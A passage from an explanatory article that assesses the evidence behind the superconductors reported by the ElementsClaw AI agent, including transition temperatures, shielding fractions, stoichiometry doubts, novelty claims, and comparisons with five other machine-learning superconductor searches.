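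The predicted temperatures were too high wherever the paper gives a specific value or a useful lower limit. Zr₃ScRe₈ became superconducting at least 2.5 K below its predicted temperature, and Hf₂₁Re₂₅ did so 4.4 K below. Zr₂VRe₃ did not superconduct in bulk at any temperature the team reached.

### Why the reported temperatures changed

Early reports gave critical temperatures of 6.8 K for Zr₃ScRe₈ and 6.7 K for HfZrRe₄. Later ones give 6.5 K and 5.9 K. The higher figures are the temperatures at which the resistance starts to fall, and the lower ones come from the magnetic measurements. Li and colleagues give both kinds for four compounds:

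| Compound | Resistance starts to fall (K) | Resistance reaches zero (K) | Magnetic transition (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zr₃ScRe₈ | 6.8 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| HfZrRe₄ | 6.7 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | 5.1 | below 3 | 3.5 |
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The magnetic value is the more cautious choice because resistance can start to fall when only a small part of the sample superconducts, and that part may have an unusual composition.

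The team explains the gap differently, writing that a continuous superconducting path, and with it zero resistance, usually forms at a slightly higher temperature than the bulk magnetic response. This fits HfZrRe₄ but not the other three compounds, where the magnetic response begins while the sample still has some resistance, before a continuous path has formed. In those compounds, separate grains may have started to expel the magnetic field before they linked up. The resistance tests also used a solid slice, while the magnetic tests used packed powder, so a difference of a few tenths of a kelvin is not surprising.

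The resistance of Zr₄VRe₇ falls to zero over a range of more than 2 K, compared with 0.6 K for HfZrRe₄. The most likely cause is an uneven composition, in which regions with less vanadium superconduct at higher temperatures. Heating an ingot for days after melting often evens out such differences, but the team does not mention doing this.

### Zr₃ScRe₈ and the hafnium–zirconium compounds

The evidence that Zr₃ScRe₈ and HfZrRe₄ are superconductors is strong. Both reach zero resistance and expel the magnetic field from more than 90% of their volume, which is too large a response for a trace impurity to produce. Their X-ray patterns match the expected structure, with little sign of other phases.

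Specific heat would be an even better test. The heat needed to warm a superconductor by one degree jumps at the critical temperature, and the size of the jump depends on how much of the material is superconducting. A shielding measurement can overstate that amount, because a superconducting layer on the outside of a grain also shields the inside from the magnetic field. Li and colleagues do not report specific heat for any of the samples.

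The results for HfZr₃Re₈ and Hf₃ZrRe₈ are harder to interpret. Their transition temperatures are within 0.2 K of HfZrRe₄'s, which lies between them in composition, but their shielding fractions are only 24%. If all three samples are nearly pure and share the same structure, as the X-ray patterns suggest, their fractions should be similar. Finer powder could explain the difference, because a magnetic field penetrates a short distance into any superconductor and can fill a very small grain. The team does not comment on the difference. A minor impurity could not account for a fraction as large as 24%, so these two compounds probably do superconduct.

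### Zr₄VRe₇

Zr₄VRe₇ is also a convincing superconductor, with a shielding fraction of more than half, though the paper gives inconsistent figures. The main text puts the fraction above 70% at 2 K, while the supplement gives 68% before the shape correction and 57% after it. The main text seems to use the uncorrected value, rounded up. The corrected value of 57% is the one to compare with the other samples.

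The X-ray result is at least as important, because it supports the hexagonal structure that ElementsClaw predicted over the one in the GNoME database. The refinement has a misfit of about 5%. Vanadium has 23 electrons and rhenium 75, so the same data could also show which rhenium sites the vanadium atoms occupy. This would help explain why Zr₂VRe₃ failed.

### Hf₂₁Re₂₅ and the missing hafnium

Hf₂₁Re₂₅ has the weakest evidence of the claimed discoveries. Its resistance falls to zero at 2 K, but a single connected thread of another superconductor could cause that. Its shielding fraction is 3%, and the team puts the sample's purity at more than 95%, so impurities could take up more of the sample than the part known to superconduct.

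A more favourable explanation for the low figure is that the measurement of Hf₂₁Re₂₅ may have stopped when the magnetic transition was still far from complete. The transition starts at 2.5 K, and the measurement may have gone down only to about 2 K, the temperature at which the team quotes its result for Zr₄VRe₇. Cooling the sample to 0.5 K would show whether the fraction keeps rising.

Li and colleagues rule out two impurities as the source of the signal. They suppressed HfRe₂ by adding more hafnium, and its critical temperature is well above 2.5 K in any case. X-rays showed a trace of leftover hafnium, but pure hafnium superconducts only below 0.12 K. The team therefore concludes that the signal must come from the main phase.

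That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because the proportions do not add up:

1. The formula Hf₂₁Re₂₅ needs 0.84 hafnium atoms for each rhenium atom.
2. The best sample started with 1.2 hafnium atoms for each rhenium atom.
3. If all the rhenium went into Hf₂₁Re₂₅, 0.36 hafnium atoms per rhenium atom would be left over.
4. That is 0.36 out of 2.2, or about 16% of all the atoms in the pellet.

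A 16% surplus is hard to reconcile with a trace of hafnium and a purity above 95%. Some hafnium may have evaporated or formed an oxide skin, but the sample would have to lose 30% of its hafnium to remove the whole surplus. Some may also be present in a form that gives only weak X-ray peaks. Any hafnium left from this melt could contain dissolved rhenium, so its critical temperature may differ from that of the pure metal. Mapping the sample's chemical composition with an electron microscope would show where the surplus went.

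In the 29 April version, Li and colleagues write that the compound's low Tc means it "is not a high-performance discovery", but they value it as a test of whether the agent can find overlooked superconductors in databases. The 3% matters more for that purpose than the low Tc.

### Why did Zr₂VRe₃ fail?

The calculations supported Zr₂VRe₃ more strongly than any other compound on the agent's shortlist. Its predicted Tc was the second-highest among the 53 candidates, and Elements-C rated it almost certain to superconduct. The team also ran the full two-day calculation, which they say suggested "theoretical potential" for superconductivity. They published the settings and the formula for Tc but not the resulting temperature, so readers can't tell whether the calculation agreed with the 11 K or gave a much lower temperature.

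The X-ray pattern showed that the synthesis had produced the intended compound. But the sample still had electrical resistance at 2 K, the lowest temperature the team reports. It gave a faint magnetic signal at about 8.5 K, from 0.3% of its volume according to the main text and about 1% according to the supplement. The shape correction cannot explain this difference, since it barely changes such small values. Both figures are far too low for the signal to come from the main phase.

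The team attributes the signal to a trace impurity, which it does not identify. One candidate is ZrV₂, a well-known superconductor with a critical temperature between 8 and 9 K that could form from the same ingredients. Attributing the signal to the compound itself would have implied a critical temperature of 8.5 K, higher than that of any of the four superconductors in the abstract.

Li and colleagues blame the failure on magnetic vanadium atoms, which would break up electron pairs. This explanation is questionable because vanadium is not magnetic in every metal, and pure vanadium superconducts at 5.4 K. The superconductors that the agent recovered from the literature include V₃Ga at 15 K, V₃Al at 10.4 K and VRu at 4.2 K. ZrV₂, which has two vanadium atoms for every zirconium atom, also superconducts. The strongest evidence against the explanation is Zr₄VRe₇, which contains vanadium and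 superconducts at 3.5 K.

But Zr₄VRe₇ does not refute the explanation, because only one in 12 of its atoms is vanadium, half the proportion in Zr₂VRe₃. If the two share a framework, as their formulas suggest, they form a series with ZrRe₂, which has no vanadium. Older reference tables put the critical temperature of ZrRe₂ at about 6 to 7 K.

In 1960, Alexei Abrikosov and Lev Gor'kov worked out how magnetic atoms lower the critical temperature. The decline is gradual at first, then steepens until superconductivity vanishes at a certain concentration. If ZrRe₂ starts at 6.5 K and one vanadium atom lowers this to 3.5 K, their theory implies that one atom provides about 60% of the pair-breaking needed to end superconductivity. Two atoms would provide 120%, so the compound would not superconduct at all:

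| Vanadium atoms per 12 atoms | Compound | Measured Tc (K) | If vanadium breaks pairs magnetically (K) | If Tc falls in a straight line (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ZrRe₂ | about 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 1 | Zr₄VRe₇ | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Zr₂VRe₃ | none down to 2 | none | 0.5 |

(The first two rows are inputs to both calculations, and only the last is a prediction.)

The measurement is therefore consistent with the magnetic explanation, but also with the possibility that each vanadium atom lowers the critical temperature by 3 K for some other reason. In that case, the critical temperature of Zr₂VRe₃ would be about 0.5 K, below the measured range.

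The paper contains such a reason. Li and colleagues write, when explaining how they chose Zr₃ScRe₈, that replacing atoms in the rhenium layers disrupts the electronic structure and often weakens or destroys superconductivity. In both compounds, vanadium replaces rhenium and has two fewer outer electrons. In their section on the two-day calculation, they also mention defects, impurities and small departures from the exact formula as general reasons why experiments disagree with theory.

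How to improve the agent depends on which explanation is correct. If vanadium is magnetic in this compound, the training data should include calculations that account for magnetism. If the problem is the electronic structure, an ordinary calculation should have shown it, and the error may come from the approximations or from a difference between the real crystal and the ideal one.

Several tests could separate these possibilities. Magnetic atoms would give a characteristic magnetic response that grows as the sample cools, even without superconductivity. A calculation that lets electrons of opposite spin behave differently would show whether vanadium should have a magnetic moment here, but the team's description of its calculation does not mention this option. Chemists could also replace the vanadium with niobium, which has the same number of outer electrons but is much less prone to magnetism.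 If the niobium compound also failed, magnetism would be an unlikely cause.

### The HfZrRe control

HfZrRe separated into different phases, as the agent's stability estimate had predicted, but a failed attempt by arc melting cannot show that a compound is unstable. An arc-melted ingot cools within seconds or minutes, and the phases that solidify first are not always the most stable ones. Hf₂₁Re₂₅, which does exist, also separated when the team melted hafnium and rhenium in its exact proportions. A better test would be to compare the phases in the HfZrRe ingot with the mixture that the agent's calculation predicts, but the team does not say which phases formed.

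### How new are the compounds?

Hf₂₁Re₂₅ is a known crystal that the agent took from the MPDS database, and crystallographers described its structure type in the 1980s. The new claim is that it superconducts. Chang reports DAMO as saying that the tool found "four previously unknown compounds", which is wrong for at least this one.

The paper more carefully describes the four materials as novel superconductors rather than novel compounds, and it calls Hf₂₁Re₂₅ "database-latent". The team argues that none of the four had a confirmed report of superconductivity and that the agent reached each by a different route. In the 29 April version, Li and colleagues claim only that structured databases had not recorded the superconductivity of Hf₂₁Re₂₅, so an old paper could still contain a measurement.

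Whether the three hafnium–zirconium compounds count as new depends on the definition, because their compositions lie between those of two known superconductors, HfRe₂ and ZrRe₂. Hafnium replaces a quarter of the zirconium in HfZr₃Re₈, half in HfZrRe₄ and three-quarters in Hf₃ZrRe₈. The same older tables list a transition temperature of roughly 5 K for HfRe₂.

Linear interpolation would have predicted these results closely. A straight line between 6.5 K for ZrRe₂ and 5 K for HfRe₂ gives 6.1, 5.8 and 5.4 K for the three mixtures, in order of increasing hafnium. The measured values are 5.9, 5.9 and 5.7 K, an average difference of about 0.2 K. That is smaller than Elements-T's error on any compound in the table for which it made a specific prediction.

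Researchers were already mixing hafnium and zirconium to make superconductors in the 1970s, when they combined HfV₂ and ZrV₂ and reached a transition temperature of about 10 K, higher than that of either compound alone. There may be no published measurement of HfZrRe₄ itself, but a specialist would have expected it to become superconducting at about 6 K.

Zr₃ScRe₈ is arguably somewhat more novel, because replacing zirconium with scandium changes the number of outer electrons and the effect is harder to guess. Zr₄VRe₇ is even less obvious, because vanadium replaces some of the rhenium.

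The compounds' relationship to ZrRe₂ is slightly uncertain. Li and colleagues give the symmetry of the hexagonal compounds, and of the "parent phase" they resemble, as P6/mmm, but the standard symbol for ZrRe₂ is P6₃/mmc, which describes a different arrangement. If P6/mmm is right, the compounds differ from ZrRe₂ more than their formulas suggest. A misprint or a mislabelled file seems more likely, because the 12-atom pattern and the kagome layers of rhenium both match ZrRe₂. Publishing the refined atomic positions would settle the question.

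### The A-Lab dispute

Chemists had a similar argument in 2023 and 2024 about the novelty of compounds made by A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. A-Lab mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products by X-ray diffraction. In November 2023, its builders reported in *Nature* that it had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues examined the published X-ray patterns and concluded in 2024 that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their two main objections were that the automated Rietveld refinements were often too poor to establish what the robots had made, and that the predictions ignored disorder. A predicted compound would have two metals on separate sites, but in the real product the metals shared those sites at random,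 and the result was often an alloy or solid solution that chemists already knew. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that people could analyse the patterns better but defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

The objection about disorder applies to the hafnium–zirconium compounds, which Elements-G could represent only as ordered crystals. In ZrRe₂, all the zirconium sites are equivalent, so hafnium atoms occupying specific sites would lower the crystal's symmetry and add weak peaks to the X-ray pattern. The team does not report looking for such peaks. Li and colleagues describe three candidates as solid solutions in the 29 April version, which concedes that the atoms mix at random, but the introduction to the revised paper no longer includes that description.

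ElementsClaw is less exposed to the criticism in other ways. The team made only eight samples, published a refined pattern for each of the six superconductors and reported the compound that failed. Their main claim is also about superconductivity rather than crystal structure. HfZrRe₄ superconducts at 5.9 K whether or not its atoms are ordered, so disorder undermines the claim that it is a new crystal but not the measurement.

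The team that built the agent made all these measurements, but other laboratories could repeat them fairly easily. The metals are commercially available, the recipes use the exact proportions of the formulas (except for Hf₂₁Re₂₅), and many university physics departments can measure resistance and magnetism down to 2 K. Hf₂₁Re₂₅ should be retested first, with a specific-heat measurement below 2 K, because a repeat is most likely to change the conclusion about that compound.

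## Comparison with other computer-guided searches for superconductors

Researchers had used machine learning to find new superconductors before ElementsClaw appeared in 2026. Those searches started from different materials and checked their candidates differently, so comparing them with ElementsClaw helps show the advantages and drawbacks of its design.

### Five other searches

The oldest of the five searches, *Closed-loop machine learning for discovery of novel superconductors* (Pogue, New and colleagues, 2022), comes from Johns Hopkins University. The team trained a model on the formulas and critical temperatures in SuperCon, then applied it to formulas from two large databases of calculated crystals. Experts chose which predictions to test, and the team retrained the model on the results, including the failures. After four rounds, testing fewer than 100 compounds, they had found one new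 superconducting phase, with a Tc of about 9 K. It contains zirconium, indium and nickel in proportions they did not determine. The model also identified five known superconductors missing from its training data.

In *Developing a Complete AI-Accelerated Workflow for Superconductor Discovery* (2025), Gibson, Hire and colleagues at the University of Florida relied more on theory. They assembled more than 1.3 million crystals, mostly by swapping elements in known metals for their neighbours in the periodic table. Neural networks filtered these first, and DFT calculations then gave a Tc above 5 K for 741 stable compounds. The team reports making two of them, both from beryllium, hafnium and niobium.

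Several of the same researchers next tried generating crystals from scratch. In *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors*, Prakash, Gibson and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model to produce structures with a requested Tc. The team used neural networks and DFT to narrow the model's 200,000 structures to 773, and made 18 of them.

Members of the international SuperC consortium searched a single family of kagome compounds with machine learning and DFT. *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2* (Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues, 2025) reports two confirmed superconductors, both with transition temperatures below 1 K.

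The fifth search, *InvDesFlow* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), was entirely computational. It was done at Renmin University, which also helped to build ElementsClaw. The team trained a generator on just 105 superconductors and kept 74 new structures with a predicted Tc of at least 15 K. They ran DFT on three of these and found two to be stable. One has a calculated Tc of 15.9 K, and the other has a calculated Tc of 24.1 K but needs about 50,000 atmospheres of pressure.

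| Search | Starting pool | Filter | Compounds made | New superconductors | Measured Tc (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pogue and colleagues | Formulas in two databases | Learned Tc, then experts | Fewer than 100 | 1 | about 9 |
| Gibson and colleagues | 1.3 million crystals | Neural networks, then DFT | 2 | 2 | 3.2 and 4.2 |
| Prakash and colleagues | 200,000 generated crystals | Neural networks, then DFT | 18 | 9 samples superconducted | 4.8–9.7 |
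| Albu Mustaf and colleagues | One kagome family | Machine learning, then DFT | 2 | 2 | 0.81 and 0.95 |
| Han and colleagues | Generated crystals | Neural networks, DFT for three | None | – | – |
| ElementsClaw | 72,000 crystals, later 2.4 million, plus generated ones | Learned estimates | 7, plus a control | 6 samples superconducted | 2.5–6.5 |

### What a full calculation catches

ElementsClaw saves most of its time by skipping DFT. Li and colleagues describe a full Tc calculation for only one of the compounds they made, whereas the Florida and SuperC teams calculated Tc for every finalist. Gibson and colleagues ran 866 full calculations in their last step, and 741 confirmed a Tc above 5 K. The other 125, about one in seven, were false positives from the neural networks. At two days per calculation, one machine would need almost five years for those 866 and more than 370 years for ElementsClaw's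 68,000 candidates.

A test of the lattice vibrations removed far more candidates. A structure fails this test if a small push would make its atoms slide into a different arrangement. Only 1,818 of the 6,173 generated structures that had passed the energy limit of Prakash and colleagues also passed the vibration test. ElementsClaw's built-in procedures do not include such a test. The omission probably matters less for the structures it generates, because it keeps only those within 0.05 eV per atom of the hull, while Prakash and colleagues allowed 0.2. In a later Florida search with the 0.05 limit, most candidates that passed the energy test were also stable against vibrations. But ElementsClaw did not apply its limit to the list of 68,000.

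The vibration test can also reject real superconductors. The SuperC team at first overlooked LuRu₃B₂ because its calculated vibrations suggested it might be unstable, but the compound exists and superconducts at 0.95 K.

### What a full calculation misses

DFT did not give the other teams accurate critical temperatures (Tc). The nine Florida samples that superconducted had an average calculated Tc of 12.9 K and an average measured Tc of 6.6 K. YRu₃B₂ had a predicted Tc of 3.37 K and a measured Tc of 0.81 K. Elements-T also tends to overestimate Tc, so replacing it with full DFT calculations would probably not fix the problem.

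Part of the error comes from the customary value for the repulsion between electrons, μ\*. Gibson and colleagues chose 0.21 instead of 0.1 because it gave the right Tc for Be₂Nb₃, the known superconductor from which they had derived their two compounds. This change and a finer calculation lowered the prediction for Be₂Hf₂Nb from 14.9 to 9.3 K, still well above the measured 3.2 K. ElementsClaw could use the same approach with little extra computation by choosing μ\* to fit ZrRe₂, then putting its predicted λ and vibration frequency for the related rhenium compounds into the formula.

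The more serious problem is that the predicted crystal may never form. Prakash and colleagues published X-ray patterns for 11 of their 18 samples, and none matched the prediction. Most were alloys with the elements mixed at random, or mixtures of known compounds. This happened even to MoNbTa₂ and MoNb₂Ta, which DFT had placed below the convex hull. Another sample, Re₄TaZr, had a calculated Tc of 18.7 K and superconducted at 5.25 K, but the signal may well have come from ZrRe₂ in the sample, which has a Tc of 6.4 K.

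ElementsClaw has the same limitation, but it affected the results less because hafnium and zirconium are so alike that mixing them barely changes the Tc. Mixing molybdenum and tantalum changes it more.

The Florida group has since dropped DFT too. *Towards Experimentally Realizable Superconductors with Disorder-Aware Guided Diffusion* describes a search that uses learned models throughout and accepts "some loss of predictive accuracy" for speed. The search also has a filter that ElementsClaw lacks, a classifier that estimates from the formula whether different elements will share sites.

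The group had some laboratory evidence for this filter. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that databases list as stable or nearly stable. Eleven had both a low predicted risk of disorder and good predicted stability. Eight of those formed an ordered compound of the intended composition, and none of the other 23 did.

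A disorder filter would therefore be a sensible addition to ElementsClaw, and it would need much less computation than DFT. However, the classifier would probably have rejected HfZrRe₄ and its two relatives, which do superconduct. For a user who wants superconductors of any kind, flagging likely disordered materials would be better than rejecting them.

### What automated reading adds

In the other five searches, people checked the literature. For example, Prakash and colleagues' generator proposed Nb₆GaSi, with a predicted Tc of 36 K, but researchers had studied nearly the same material in 1982 and found a Tc below 21 K. The team removed it from their candidates, along with other variants of the same well-studied structure.

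Databases alone are an unreliable way to tell whether a compound is new. Di Gianluca and colleagues relied mainly on them to exclude known compounds, but a later literature search showed that three of their 34 targets were already known. A 1974 paper had reported a fourth without giving its structure. One of the known compounds, YSnCu, is in the ICSD, yet the Materials Project labels it "theoretical". ElementsClaw relied on the same kind of label when it cut its shortlist to 53.

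ElementsClaw's clearest advantage over the other searches is that it reads the literature automatically. The latest Florida paper lists "literature-aware novelty checks" among the improvements its search needs. But ElementsClaw has not run this check on most of its 68,000 candidates.

The risk is that the software will rely on an incomplete record. Pogue and colleagues encountered an example in ZrNi₂In, a compound close to their new phase. A 1999 paper reported no superconductivity in it. In 2004, members of the same group reported at a conference that it superconducts at 9 K, but Pogue and colleagues could find no archival paper on the result. A program that read only the 1999 paper would label ZrNi₂In a non-superconductor and might then train a classifier on that label. The 2004 talk also casts some doubt on how new Pogue and colleagues' phase was, since that phase also superconducts at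 9 K.

### Learning from failures

Of these searches, only the Johns Hopkins one retrained its model on its own failed samples. The argument for doing so is strong, because SuperCon contains few negative results, and Pogue and colleagues showed that even a good model fails on groups of materials unlike those in its training data. Testing the model's wrong predictions supplies negative examples for the kinds of materials it gets wrong.

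ElementsClaw takes its negative examples from published papers. This gave it 385 without any laboratory work, several times as many as the Johns Hopkins team could have produced from fewer than 100 compounds. But different laboratories make samples differently and cool them to different minimum temperatures. In a follow-up paper, *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues, 2026), some of the Johns Hopkins researchers call uniformly collected data central to the earlier success. ElementsClaw could also use such data, starting with Zr₂VRe₃.

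It is uncertain how much the feedback helped. Pogue and colleagues say that closing the loop can more than double the success rate, but they compare their search with a separate, human-led effort in which about 3% of more than 1,000 compounds superconducted. Their search had six successes in fewer than 100 compounds, but five were rediscoveries. Counting only the new phase, the success rate is just over 1%, lower than that of the human-led effort. They also did not run a matching search without feedback.

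The evidence from Bassen and colleagues is also mixed. They compared recipes from chemists and language models for making oxides, then gave both a second try at the failures. Both then produced successful recipes for La₄Ni₃O₁₀, which they had failed to do the first time. Overall success rates did not clearly improve, partly because the second round contained a larger share of hard targets.

Han and colleagues got quicker feedback by adding the superconductors they had found by calculation to the training set. *InvDesFlow-AL* (2025) extends this approach by using a neural network and DFT together to choose which new examples to add. This can improve a model's agreement with DFT, but it cannot reveal where DFT is wrong. Such a training set might have included Zr₂VRe₃ as a positive example, since the full calculation suggested that it could superconduct.

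### Why the success rates cannot be ranked

ElementsClaw's six successes out of seven look much better than nine out of 18, but the two teams used different tests. Prakash and colleagues first dipped each sample into liquid helium, which detects superconductivity only above 4.2 K. A sample that superconducts at 3 K would count as a failure. The same cut-off changes the other scores:

| Search | Superconductors reported | Superconductors above 4.2 K |
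|---|---|---|
| ElementsClaw | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Prakash and colleagues | 9 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Gibson and colleagues | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Albu Mustaf and colleagues | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

With so few samples, the difference between four of seven and nine of 18 means nothing.

The targets also differed in difficulty. Gibson and colleagues chose compounds whose parent was a known superconductor, and most of ElementsClaw's samples are close relatives of ZrRe₂. Prakash and colleagues excluded two-element compounds and variants of a famous superconducting family because others had studied them thoroughly. That lowered their odds of success but made any discovery more valuable.

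A stricter definition of success would change the ranking again. Di Gianluca and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if the predicted ordered structure forms and nobody has reported the compound before. None of the Florida diffusion samples would qualify, and ElementsClaw's three hafnium–zirconium compounds most likely wouldn't either, because the two metals probably mix at random. LuRu₃B₂ and YRu₃B₂ have far lower critical temperatures, but the evidence for them is better than for any of ElementsClaw's compounds. Each expels the magnetic field from at least 90% of its volume and shows the jump in specific heat that Li and colleagues did not test for. A separate paper, *YRu3B2* (2025), also reports the yttrium compound as a kagome superconductor.

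Success rates for making predicted compounds vary widely, even when superconductivity isn't required. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one study in which 15 of 16 targets formed and another in which none of 15 did. The first study stayed within a single, well-understood chemical family. They also report that the A-Lab team has corrected its disputed count of compounds made from 41 of 58 to 36 of 57, and that the new figure still includes partly disordered versions of the targets.

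Incomplete reporting is another problem. The papers by Li et al. and Prakash et al. list their failures by name, but those on the beryllium and kagome compounds each report two successes and no failures, so readers can learn little from them about how often the method works.

Computed success rates are no more reliable. Prakash and colleagues calculated that their generator was about 135 times as productive as swapping elements in known crystals, because 2.3% of its distinct structures passed every test, compared with 0.017% for element swapping. Their colleagues later put about 100,000 structures from each method through identical filters. The newer generator yielded 32 stable candidates with a predicted Tc above 5 K, and element swapping yielded 34. When compounds of hydrogen and technetium were excluded, element swapping yielded 30 and the generator 13. Most of the 135-fold advantage seems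 to have come from comparing different pools and counting only distinct structures.

### Was ElementsClaw the first?

Chang reports that DAMO calls ElementsClaw the industry's first AI agent for discovering superconducting materials. The Chinese phrase in 赵's article, 行业内首个, can also mean "the first in its field". With either meaning, the claim to be first depends on the word "agent".

Researchers had used AI to find superconductors before ElementsClaw. Pogue and colleagues claimed "the first ML-guided discovery of a novel superconductor" in 2022, and the Florida and SuperC teams had reported their own discoveries by the end of 2025. Those searches relied on fixed procedures or human planners, and no language model chose which tools to run.

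ElementsClaw was also not the first such agent in materials science. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey from March, already describes several, including AtomAgents, which designs alloys. In December, *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery* (2025) presented a team of language models that plans quantum-mechanical calculations.

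The closest precedent for superconductors is *Large Language Models for Superconductor Discovery*, also from December 2025. Its software extracted 78,203 records from papers, and its trained models then identified unreported materials with a predicted Tc above 10 K. But it used a pipeline rather than an agent that plans its own steps, and nobody had tested the candidates.

None of these systems combines a language-model agent, a search for superconductors and laboratory confirmation. DAMO's claim to be first is therefore plausible if it means the first to combine all three. Rong's claim that these are the first confirmed superconductors discovered by an AI agent is harder to accept, because people directed much of the search.
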